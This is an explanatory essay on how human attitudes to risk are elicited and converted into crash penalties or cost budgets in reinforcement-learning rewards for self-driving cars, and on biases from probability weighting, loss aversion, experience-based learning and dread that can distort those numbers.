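# Psychological biases in the risk preferences people give for machine objectives

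## How does a person's attitude to risk become a number in a machine's objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to make its total score as high as possible. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. Researchers use reward functions to train robots, driving software and language models. When the machine's actions can hurt someone, the reward function sets, explicitly or implicitly, how much harm counts relative to finishing tasks.

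Designers may pick that exchange rate themselves, ask users, operators or the public for it, or infer it from people's choices. Decades of research on judgement show that people's answers to questions about risk shift with the size of the probability, the kind of hazard, and the wording and form of the question. A machine trained on a shifted answer carries the shift into every decision it makes. The damage depends on where the number appears in the objective and how the answer is converted into that number. A self-driving car that can either set out or stay parked is about the simplest case.

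### The penalty weight

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reproduce a reward function that Isele and colleagues built for a car crossing an intersection. The car gets +1 for arriving, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for each 0.2-second time step. The amount subtracted for one unit of harm is the penalty weight, written k, so here k is 10. This number matters only relative to the other terms, such as the +1 for arriving, so the car would behave the same if the designers doubled every term.

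Inferring a risk preference from that ratio requires a rule for combining outcomes with their probabilities. Reinforcement learning normally uses expected utility, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds the products. A machine that maximises its expected total reward is maximising expected utility, with total reward as the utility. It therefore applies this rule to any human answer that goes into the reward function, whatever the person had in mind.

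Let a completed trip be worth 1, staying parked 0, and a crash −k. If the chance of a crash is q, setting out is worth (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−k). A person's indifference point is the value of q at which setting out is exactly as good as staying parked, so that

(1 − q) − qk = 0, and therefore k = (1 − q)/q.

Solving for q gives q = 1/(1 + k). The theory's continuity axiom guarantees that such a point exists. Under this axiom, if a crash is worse than staying parked, and staying parked is worse than arriving, then some gamble between crashing and arriving is exactly as good as staying parked.

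If someone finds driving and staying home equally good when the crash risk q is 1 in 21, their penalty k is 20. At 1 in 1000, k is 999. For small q, k is very nearly 1/q, so an error that divides q by some factor multiplies k by about the same factor. If some quirk of the question leads a person to answer 1 in 2000 instead of 1 in 1000, k rises from 999 to 1999.

Isele's k of 10 corresponds to indifference at a 1 in 11 (9 per cent) chance of crashing, but only if staying parked scores 0. The time penalty, which seems to concern only punctuality, lowers that score. A car that waits out the 20-second limit of the simpler scenarios loses 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. With staying parked at −1, the tolerated risk doubles to 2 in 11, leaving aside the time the crossing itself takes.

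### The cost budget

Designers can also keep harm out of the score and cap it. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard form, a constrained Markov decision process. Write π for a policy, the rule by which the machine picks an action in each situation, R(π) for its expected total reward and C(π) for its expected total harm. The machine then has to

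maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost budget. If each crash counts as 1 and nothing else counts, d is the expected number of crashes that the designer will allow per trip.

The limit has to be on the same scale as the sum it limits, which is easy to get wrong. Many algorithms discount later events, multiplying by a factor such as 0.99 at each step. A crash at step 100 then counts as about 0.37 of a crash, so the machine no longer enforces the limit that a person stated in crashes per trip.

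Budgets and penalty weights are two descriptions of one trade-off, and the Lagrangian shows why. This is the expression

L(π, k) = R(π) − k × (C(π) − d).

For a fixed k, the term k × d is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L also maximises R(π) − k × C(π), an ordinary reward function with penalty weight k. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes the multiplier in this expression as a penalty coefficient. The algorithm searches for k instead of asking anyone for it, raising k for as long as expected harm exceeds d. The value it settles on is the slope of the trade-off curve, or the extra reward the machine could earn per unit of extra harm if the designer allowed slightly more.

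Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the match is exact if rewards are bounded, some policy meets the budget with room to spare (Slater's condition), and the machine can choose among all randomised policies. The proof relies on randomisation. Any blend of two policies' long-run behaviour is itself the long-run behaviour of some policy, so the curve of best reward against permitted harm is concave, and every point on it has a slope. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses the same constrained form, again with Slater's condition, for systems trained on human preferences from more than one source.

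Paternain and colleagues call the relation between weights and limits "not trivial", and the parked car illustrates why. Suppose the car crashes on 1 trip in 500 and the limit d is 1 in 1000. The best permitted policy is to drive on half the days, chosen at random. The matching weight k is 499, at which driving and staying parked score equally. If engineers improve the car until it crashes on 1 trip in 2000, it can drive every day and stay within the limit, so the matching weight falls to 0. The same d therefore corresponds to different values of k, depending on the car. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show more generally that the right weight depends on how the environment responds to the machine's actions, which designers usually do not know beforehand.

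A respondent could easily answer "one in a thousand" both when asked for an indifference point and when asked for a ceiling, without noticing that the two answers are different instructions. If the figure is an indifference point, then k = 999, so the 1-in-500 car stays parked every day and there is still a reward for making the 1-in-2000 car safer. If the figure is a ceiling, the 1-in-500 car can go out half the time and there is no reward for making the 1-in-2000 car safer.

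In some cases, too, no fixed weight works. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem. But almost every weighting of the three regions leads the robot to neglect a requirement, and the one weighting that makes the coin-tossing policy optimal makes every other policy optimal too. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give an example from ordinary optimisation, without randomising, where every weight produces a solution that either breaks the limit or overshoots it and needlessly loses performance. They also report that it took seven full training runs to bring a neural network to a target of 50 per cent sparsity (half its connections removed) by adjusting a penalty. They advise stating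 a budget when a requirement is non-negotiable and keeping penalties for preferences that are open to trade, which seems right, but the designer then has to know which kind of preference people are expressing.

### What designers chose without asking

The best evidence that experts may not set these numbers sensibly without consulting the public is an audit that Knox and colleagues first circulated in 2021 and published in 2023. They gathered 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and reconstructed 10 of the reward functions in detail, largely by writing to the authors. Nine gave enough information to score three imaginary trips: one that succeeds, one that ends in a crash halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place.

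Under 7 of the 9 reward functions, the crash scored higher than staying parked. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, shows how this happens. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage, so a car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre trip scores about 500 points more than one that stays parked.

Knox and colleagues then converted each indifference point into kilometres per crash, which is (k + 0.5) × trip length in the notation used here, since at indifference there are k completed trips for every half-finished one. They also estimated kilometres per crash for American drivers from police-reported collisions, including a rough figure for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. Under all 9 reward functions, driving at the drunk teenagers' crash rate scored at least as well as staying parked. Even under the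 most cautious of them, driving was worthwhile at up to 2000 times that crash rate. Its crash penalty looks severe before conversion, at 1000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a crash at v metres per second, or 100,500 points at 10 metres per second.

The comparison is crude, because the teenager's figure comes from multiplying a sober crash rate by 37 and one of the nine systems was playing a racing game, which should not be held to road standards. Neither point does much to explain a factor of 2000. A better defence of the designers' numbers is that a heavy penalty early in training can teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. All 8 teams that described their process had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Their numbers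 reflect what made learning work, not anyone's view of acceptable risk. That is the reason to ask people for their risk preferences, although the audit is not evidence that they would supply better numbers.

Later reviews found much the same practice. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) report that most published driving rewards add their terms together. A hand-set collision penalty is therefore often hard to interpret, because its effect depends on all the other terms. They found no framework for validating reward functions apart from Knox's manual checks. A follow-up by Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), *Balancing Progress and Safety*, describes how a car may still ram an obstacle instead of waiting behind it, because the penalties for waiting add up. Their own reward also penalises risky situations short of a crash,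 and at simulated intersections it cut collisions by an average of 21 per cent compared with baseline rewards. They still tuned the weight on its crash term empirically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, reports a shift from hand-set weights to weights fitted to expert driving and reward models trained on pairwise preferences.

Some recent driving research still uses low collision penalties. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives a reward of 2.0 for reaching a goal and subtracts 0.5 for a collision in its simple reward and 3.0 in its complex one. Counting only those two terms, on a trip with a single goal, an agent would be indifferent between attempting the trip and not attempting it at crash probabilities of 80 and 40 per cent respectively. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026),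 each waypoint earns 0.25, while the weight on hitting another vehicle is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and scaled up with speed. These are research settings for training in simulation, so it would be unfair to read them as anyone's opinion about road deaths, and they leave open what the penalty should be on a real road.

### Ways of asking, and what counts as bias

Elicitation means getting a preference from a person through a question, a choice, a rating or a demonstration. The methods differ mainly in how much work the designer does to turn the person's answer into a number.

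| Method | What the person does | How the number follows |
|---|---|---|
| Direct number | States a penalty for a crash, or a ceiling on crashes | The answer is k or d |
| Indifference question | Names the crash probability at which driving and staying parked are equally good | k = (1 − q)/q |
| Pairwise choice | Picks one of two options, usually many times | The switching point brackets q, or a statistical model estimates k |
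| Rating | Marks an outcome, or their own appetite for risk, on a scale | The designer assigns a setting to each score |
| Demonstration | Drives or acts while a system records | An algorithm infers the k under which that behaviour would be best |

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which concerns AI agents that act on a user's behalf, describes several ways to measure a person's attitude to risk. One is a price list devised by the economists Holt and Laury. In each of ten rows, a person chooses between a safe gamble paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one paying $3.85 or $0.10, and the chance of the higher prize rises from row to row. Someone who cares only about expected money switches to the risky gamble at the fifth row, and a cautious person switches later. Another method asks people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the paper's illustration, an agent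 would send a user who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and a user who answers 9 or 10 one hour before. The designer chooses these hours, because the rating alone does not determine them.

Researchers sometimes combine methods. *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (2023), for example, used both a questionnaire on risk-taking and people's choices among a robot's possible paths. However, preference questions in robotics often show outcomes that are certain. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) warns that a learning algorithm built on expected utility can mistake a person's attitude to risk for a view about the outcomes.

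Designers must also choose whom to ask. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives. Unlike a passenger, a pedestrian can be harmed in a crash without benefiting from the trip. The 1 in the formula is therefore not a benefit to the pedestrian, and a higher k from pedestrians would not be a sign of confusion. Designers may also let people decide some things and not others. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the passenger can request fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop, and each request selects a different reward. The designers set the collision penalty themselves and made it large enough to dominate the other terms of the fast-driving reward.

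An answer is biased, as the term is used here, when it changes with something the number is not meant to depend on. People can therefore disagree, or be cautious, without being biased. A crash penalty should depend on how bad the crash is and how much the trip is worth, not on whether a form mentions 1 crash in 1000 trips or 999 safe arrivals, or whether the person ticked a box or moved a slider. The definition depends on the designer's purpose, so some cases are open to dispute. For example, a person who asks for extra protection against an especially frightening kind of death may be making a mistake or stating a value. The formula gives the right k only if a person who reads "1 in 1000" treats it as 1 in 1000 when deciding.

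## Do people treat small probabilities of harm in proportion?

People usually don't treat small probabilities of harm in proportion. When they read that a loss is unlikely, most choose as if it were more likely than stated. Because of this extra caution, the formula k = (1 − q)/q can give a crash penalty ten or even a hundred times larger than their view of the crash itself would justify. People who learn about a rare harm from experience tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is.

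Prospect theory is the standard account of such choices. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to describe how people actually choose between gambles, something expected utility theory did poorly. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it into the form that most researchers now use.

### How prospect theory works

The theory starts from a reference point, the situation against which a person judges outcomes as gains or losses. For someone deciding whether to send out the self-driving car, staying parked is a natural reference point, which makes arriving a gain and crashing a loss.

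The person then attaches a value to each outcome. A gain of size x has the value x^α, and a loss of size x has the value −λx^α. The exponent α is below 1, so each further dollar matters less, and going from a $100 loss to a $200 loss feels like a bigger change than going from $1,100 to $1,200. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, which is how much more a loss weighs than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

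The person then multiplies each value by a decision weight w(p), where expected utility would use the probability p itself. Impossible events get a weight of 0 and certain ones a weight of 1, but between these ends the weight does not rise evenly. A change from 0 to 10 per cent, or from 90 to 100 per cent, has more effect on choices than a change from 30 to 40 per cent. As a result, small probabilities weigh too much and large ones too little. (When a gamble has several possible losses, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least $50. For a trip with one good and one bad ending this makes no difference.)

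A convenient formula for the weights comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), with γ between 0 and 1.

At γ = 1 the weight equals the probability, as in expected utility. As γ falls below 1, the curve bends more strongly, but it always crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, or about 37 per cent. People therefore overweight probabilities below that point and underweight those above it.

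Prelec derived the formula from a condition on preferences he called compound invariance. Suppose a person finds $10,000 for certain exactly as good as a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and a 1/2 chance of $10,000 exactly as good as a 1/6 chance of $30,000. Under expected utility, the 1/6 would have to be 1/4. Under compound invariance, the pattern must still hold when every win has to happen twice in a row, so that 1/2 becomes 1/4 and 1/6 becomes 1/36, after an adjustment to the smaller prize. The two indifferences also determine γ. They imply that w(1/6) = w(1/2)², so (ln 6)^γ = 2 × (ln 2)^γ, and γ is about 0.73.

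### The evidence from gambles

Tversky and Kahneman tested the 1992 version on 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. On a computer, each student chose between a gamble and each of a list of sure amounts. The gamble's cash equivalent was estimated from the point where the student switched. To the median student, a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $8 for certain, although its expected loss is $5. A 95 per cent chance of losing $100, which has an expected loss of $95, was as bad as losing $84 for certain.

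With gains, the students did the opposite, favouring long shots and avoiding gambles they would probably win. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. When the chance of a loss was 10 per cent or less, the case that matters most for safety, 80 per cent of their choices were cautious.

Professionals depart from expected utility too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 156 money managers to choose between contracts on the next day's movement in the Dow Jones index. One contract paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. Most managers (68 per cent) took the certain $25,000. The researchers then removed the $25,000 payment for a rise of less than 30 points from both contracts. Under expected utility, this cannot change anyone's preference, because both contracts lose the same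 payment. But 77 per cent now preferred the contract with the $75,000 prize, and 53 per cent made this inconsistent pair of choices.

These findings have held up well, although the original studies were small and many psychology findings from the same period have failed to replicate. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with the sums of money adjusted to local incomes. The results matched the original for 94 per cent of the problems and reproduced 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems on which the theory is based. The effects were often weaker than in 1979, though, and the least reliable was the reversal of people's preferences when gains become losses. The replication supports the general pattern of choices but not any particular value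 of λ or γ.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hypothetical money, which evokes little of the fear that accidents do. Some evidence suggests a similar pattern for outcomes other than money. In *Unbiased assessment of disease surveillance utilities*, people considered gambles over how quickly a disease-monitoring system raises the alarm and how often it gives false alarms. They were cautious about small probabilities of large losses and became risk-seeking as those probabilities grew.

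The pattern is clearer in group results than in individual answers. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble again in a later session, their two answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. Their caution about improbable losses was also almost unrelated to their caution about probable losses (an average correlation of 0.06). This is a problem for a designer who wants to set a machine's attitude to risk from one score between 0 and 10.

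### A penalty of 20 that becomes 2,500

Suppose that staying parked is the reference point, a completed trip is worth 1, and a person thinks a crash is as bad as 20 completed trips are good. The true penalty k is then 20. If she weights probabilities in proportion, she is indifferent between driving and staying parked when the probability of a crash, q, is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

Now let her weight probabilities by Prelec's formula with γ = 0.65, the value he uses to illustrate very small probabilities. She is indifferent when the weighted benefit of arriving equals the weighted harm of crashing:

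w(1 − q) × 1 = w(q) × 20.

The solution is q = 0.41 per cent, or about 1 in 242. At that probability, w(q) is 0.0486, and 20 times this is 0.972, which equals the weight she gives to arriving safely. She tells the designer "about 1 in 242". The designer assumes she maximises expected utility and infers a penalty of 241, about twelve times her real penalty of 20.

Loss aversion makes this worse. With λ = 2.25, the crash counts as 45 instead of 20, and solving w(1 − q) = 45 × w(q) gives q = 0.039 per cent, or 1 in 2,536. The designer infers a penalty of about 2,535. The extra factor of 2.25 raises the penalty more than tenfold because, at such small probabilities, halving the weight of a crash requires cutting its probability by much more than half.

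| How the person decides | Indifference point q | Penalty k the designer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at face value, no loss aversion | 4.8% | 20 |
| Prelec's curve with γ = 0.8 | 1.8% | 54 |
| Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curves | 1.2% | 81 |
| Prelec's curve with γ = 0.65 | 0.41% | 241 |
| The same, with λ = 1.25 | 0.23% | 443 |
| The same, with λ = 1.45 | 0.15% | 676 |
| The same, with λ = 2.25 | 0.039% | 2,535 |

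The value curve's exponent does not apply here because the 20 is already a value, not a sum of money. The same weighting would also distort a cost budget. If it led her to name a ceiling of 0.41 crashes per 100 trips instead of 4.8, the machine would work under a limit twelve times tighter. Even if the weighting is part of what she wants and the designer should leave it alone, as some theorists would argue, 241 is the wrong number for a machine that maximises expected utility across many levels of risk, because it reproduces her choice at one probability but would depart from her choices at others.

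The reference point also matters. Suppose she thinks of arriving as normal, perhaps because she makes the trip every day. Staying parked is now a loss of 1 and crashing a loss of 21. Loss aversion multiplies both, so it cancels out, and she is indifferent when w(q) = 1/21. The inferred penalty is then 255, whether λ is 1 or 2.25. A designer who does not know which reference point she used cannot tell whether to expect a penalty near 250 or 2,500.

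### How large is loss aversion?

The λ of 2.25 in the last row of the table is the median for 25 students. A recent review, *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness*, puts λ at around 2 and cites a meta-analysis with a range of 1.8 to 2.1. Some later estimates are lower. In *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023) estimated it at between 1.25 and 1.45 in 266 students in Rotterdam.

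Bleichrodt and L'Haridon ran their experiment in reply to sceptics who think loss aversion depends on the circumstances. In one of the sceptics' studies, by Ert and Erev, 78 per cent of people turned down an even chance of winning or losing 100 shekels (about $30), but only 52 per cent turned down the same bet for 10 shekels. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon object that loss aversion may only appear to vanish at small stakes, because whether someone accepts an even bet also depends on how fast the value of gains and losses levels off and how the person weights a 50 per cent chance of each. Suppose someone weights a 50 per cent chance of winning at 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of losing at 0.4. If value is otherwise linear, a person with a λ of 1.25 would be indifferent to the bet despite being loss averse.

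They therefore used a longer series of questions to separate the three. The questions produced a sequence of gains and losses, running through zero and equally spaced in value. They found loss aversion with sums in the thousands of euros, and only slightly weaker loss aversion with sums 200 times smaller. But the bets were hypothetical, while Ert and Erev's participants could lose real money from an initial endowment, so the disagreement isn't fully settled.

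*Losing my loss aversion* varied the range of gains and losses that people saw. In one session, the group that saw a wide range of gains and a narrow range of losses had a median λ of 1.54. With the ranges swapped, the median was 0.94, meaning that gains counted slightly more than losses. This is a concern for questionnaire designers, because the options they list may partly determine the answers they get.

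A crash is more like a loss of health than a loss of money, and *Ambiguity preferences for health* reports moderate loss aversion for health, somewhat lower than the usual figures for money. Together, these findings suggest that 2.25 is at the high end of a plausible range. With Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's values, the example gives an inferred penalty of roughly 440 to 680, still more than twenty times the true one.

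### Where the curve runs out

No designer would put a car on the road that crashes on 1 trip in 21, though probabilities of a few per cent are convenient for an example. Real safety budgets concern risks of 1 in 1000 and far below. At one in a million, Prelec's curve with γ = 0.65 gives a weight of 0.004, which is 4,000 times the stated probability.

That number should not go into anybody's calculations. The lowest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was 1 per cent, and they describe their own curve as a reasonably good fit only between 5 and 95 per cent. It has a different formula,

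w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

with δ = 0.69 for losses. In the middle of the range it looks very like Prelec's curve. Near zero the two have little in common:

| Stated probability | Weight on Prelec's curve (γ = 0.65) | Weight on Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 (1.8 times too high) | 0.17 (1.7 times) |
| 1% | 0.067 (6.7 times) | 0.040 (4 times) |
| 0.1% | 0.030 (30 times) | 0.0084 (8.4 times) |
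| One in a million | 0.0040 (4,000 times) | 0.000072 (72 times) |

Two probability-weighting curves that nearly agree at 10 per cent differ by a factor of more than 50 at one in a million. Prelec's values at such odds follow from compound invariance, so they are only as well supported as the assumption that this condition still holds there. Even at 1 per cent the data are inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman's median student would accept a sure loss of $3 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $200, which is 1.5 times the expected loss. To avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $400, the median student would accept a sure loss of $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss.

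People may also ignore a tiny probability. Tversky and Kahneman state that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", and their theory does not predict which will happen. Overweighting exaggerates the penalties a designer infers for moderate harms, while neglect caps the penalties for the worst ones. Suppose someone treats every risk below 1 in 10,000 as zero. They will accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of any harm, however terrible, so their indifference point can never fall below 1 in 10,000 and the inferred penalty can never rise above 9,999. If the true penalty is a million, the machine will give the harm about a hundredth of the weight it should.

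Direct evidence at 1 in 1000 is limited. One of the 1979 problems offers a choice between losing 5 for certain and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 5,000, which have the same expected loss. Most people in the original study preferred to lose the 5, as did most of Ruggeri and colleagues' sample, which fits overweighting of the small probability. But the matching problem with gains, in which the theory predicts that people will prefer the small chance of a large gain, produced the expected contrast in only 63 per cent of the countries. A single choice also shows only the direction of the distortion, not its size.

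Below 1 in 1000, people probably barely distinguish one small probability from another. Prelec gives the example of someone who prefers a sure $100,000 to an even chance of $300,000, but would swap a two-in-a-million chance of the $100,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of the $300,000. In both cases the larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one. Halving the probability seems a great sacrifice when it means giving up certainty, but negligible when both chances are tiny. On Prelec's curve, doubling a risk from one to two in a million raises its weight by only 20 per cent. A respondent could write either figure on a form without feeling much difference, but the inferred penalty would be 1,000,000 for one in a million and 500,000 for two in a million.

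### Reading about a risk and living with it

Everything so far concerns people who read a probability, but drivers, nurses and machine operators mostly learn about risks by doing something many times and seeing what happens. Psychologists study this kind of learning with the sampling paradigm. Participants see two buttons on a screen, each standing for a gamble with unknown outcomes. Each press is free and shows one outcome drawn at random. Participants can press as many times as they like before making one choice that counts.

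In a 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble attracted 36 per cent of those who read the odds and 72 per cent of those who sampled its outcomes instead. Those who sampled acted as if the rare loss mattered less than its probability warranted. Researchers call the difference between the two groups the description-experience gap.

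The most thorough assessment, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's 2018 paper *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap between the two groups was 9.7 percentage points when measured by how many choices gave less weight to the rare event, and 13.4 points when measured by how many choices matched the predictions of prospect theory.

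The gap varied widely around these averages. It was about 20 points when one option was risky and the other certain. When both were risky, it nearly disappeared on the first measure and shrank considerably on the second. It was larger for rarer events, at least when one option was safe, and it narrowed as participants worked through more problems. Paying people according to their choices had no detectable effect. Deciding whether to drive or stay parked is a choice between a rare harm and a certain outcome, the type of problem with the largest gap.

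Most of the explanation is that people sample too little. In problems with one safe option, the median participant pressed the buttons 14 times in all. Across all problems in which people could stop when they liked, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36 per cent of cases. Small samples also make rare harms look rarer than they are to most people. If a harm has a 5 per cent chance, 60 per cent of people who draw 10 times will never see it. The other 40 per cent will see it in more than 5 per cent of their draws, so the average across everyone is still right.

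This explains only part of the gap. Wulff and colleagues still found a gap in 3,681 choices where the frequency a person had seen was within a tenth of the true probability. One possible reason is that people give more weight to what they saw last, but of 21 studies that looked for this effect, 10 found it, 9 did not and 2 found the reverse.

*Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, by Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, reviews two modelling studies that compared the choices of people who learned the odds from experience with the frequencies they had actually seen. Measured this way, they overweighted rare events, and did so more strongly than people who read the odds. They appear to underweight rare events when their choices are compared with the true probabilities, largely because many of them never saw the event. Someone who has seen it once in ten draws may well be too cautious.

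Tiede and colleagues then looked at a common mixed case, where people know one option from experience and read about the other. A patient might compare a familiar medicine with a new one described in a leaflet. In two experiments, people who read about both options differed clearly from people who sampled both in how they treated outcomes and probabilities, as in earlier work. In the mixed condition, people valued outcomes and weighted probabilities the same way for the described and the sampled option, and favoured neither. They also tended to sample an experienced option more when the alternative was described. The researchers suggest that people bring the two options into a common form to compare them. If so, how people treat a described risk depends partly on how they learned about the alternative.

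### An operator and a member of the public

The difference matters when designers choose whom to ask. If a machine injures someone once in 10,000 hours on average, an operator who has supervised it for 6,000 hours has a 55 per cent chance of never having seen an injury, while a member of the public may have just read the injury rate. If the machine were ten times safer, the operator's chance of having seen no injuries would be 94 per cent, so a clean record over 6,000 hours is only weak evidence of which rate is correct.

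Based on the gambling experiments, we would expect the reader to give the injury too much weight, name a very low indifference point and so produce a high penalty. We would expect the operator to act as if the injury were less likely than it is and so produce a low one. They could differ in this way even if they agreed completely about how bad an injury is. This is a prediction rather than a finding about operators, because the evidence comes from choices between gambles for money.

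Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, make the same kind of prediction about vaccination, which they present as an extrapolation. Between 2 and 16 in every 10,000 children have a seizure with fever after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. A first-time parent who reads this may give the risk too much weight. At the lower rate, a doctor who relies on experience would have to give 3,466 vaccinations for an even chance of seeing at least one case, and 23,024 for a 99 per cent chance.

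Hertwig and Wulff conclude that when people have both experience and a description of the risk, as an operator who also reads the statistic would, experience often takes precedence and people sometimes ignore the description completely. A warning has more influence at the start than after a run of safe outcomes. They also cite an analysis of 14 classic anomalies in choices from description, most of which disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of choices with feedback. Results from Tiede and colleagues suggest that experience dominates less when the two kinds of information concern different options. The operator's penalty would therefore probably look lowest if designers inferred it from how he or she runs the machine, and closer to the reader's if they asked a question with the odds written out. This has not been tested on operators either.

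An accident could reverse the prediction for the operator. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns for at least two months after a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving rebounded, though not to its earlier level. A designer who inferred a collision penalty from these drivers' behavior would get different numbers before the crash, a month after it and in the third month, even though a collision would be just as bad each time.

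## Why do people demand more safety from unfamiliar and dreaded hazards?

People want more protection from a hazard when it frightens them, when it is new, or when they cannot control it, even if it kills no more people than a familiar one. They may therefore set a much stricter risk limit for a new machine than for a human doing the same job. Psychologists have studied the general pattern since the 1970s, mostly with hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. The best measurements for machines come from surveys about self-driving cars, although those surveys tested explanations other than dread.

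### From death rates to dread

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from statistics alone how much risk people accept. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he assumed that society had found roughly the best balance of risk and benefit for each activity by trial and error, so existing figures would show what people tolerate. He concluded that acceptable risk grows with about the cube of the benefit, and that for the same benefit the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. A designer who applied the 1,000-fold difference literally would make the cost budget d for passengers, who chose the ride, 1,000 times larger than the one for pedestrians, who did not.

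Society may not have found the best balance, though. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 people directly how acceptable they found various risks. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the procedure, which Fox-Glassman and Weber later repeated. One group ranked 30 activities and technologies by the risk of death, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. A second group scored benefits instead. Participants then marked each risk as acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and said how many times safer or riskier it should be.

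Finally, they rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. Six covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether its effects are immediate, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, whether skill can avert it, and whether it is new. The other three covered whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

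Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people tend to rate the hazards they consider voluntary as controllable and well known too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces correlated ratings with a few underlying dimensions, reduced the nine scales to two. One is unfamiliarity, or "unknown risk", which in later versions covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and delayed in their effects. The other is dread, which covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and whose risks and benefits fall on different people.

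Dread predicted what people want done about a hazard better than unfamiliarity did. According to Slovic and colleagues, the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier laypeople consider it, the more they want the risk reduced, and the more they favour strict regulation to reduce it. Experts' judgements depended much less on either factor.

*Rating the Risks*, from the same research group, compared the ratings with estimates of annual deaths, which were available for 25 of the 30 hazards. Experts' ratings followed the deaths so closely that by "risk" they seemed to mean little more than annual deaths. Laypeople's ratings followed the deaths only moderately, but in two of the three lay groups the researchers could predict the ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

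Those estimates matter because some of what looks like dread is a belief about facts. Almost 40 per cent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official study of the period estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. If someone asks for a very low limit because they expect 100,000 deaths, their request reflects their forecast as well as their attitude to risk. The designer should account for that forecast in the estimate of harm rather than in the penalty for each unit of harm.

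### Does the pattern still hold?

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. Participants ranked the risks in nearly the same order as in the original study (a rank correlation of 0.83), and the same two factors appeared. Dread accounted for more of the differences between hazards than before, and people still perceived more dreaded hazards as riskier.

The link between perceived risk and demands for safety was much weaker in 2013. In 1978, people wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they considered riskiest, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet on average people thought their current risk was about right. The participants who had scored risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer but nuclear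 power only 2.5 times safer.

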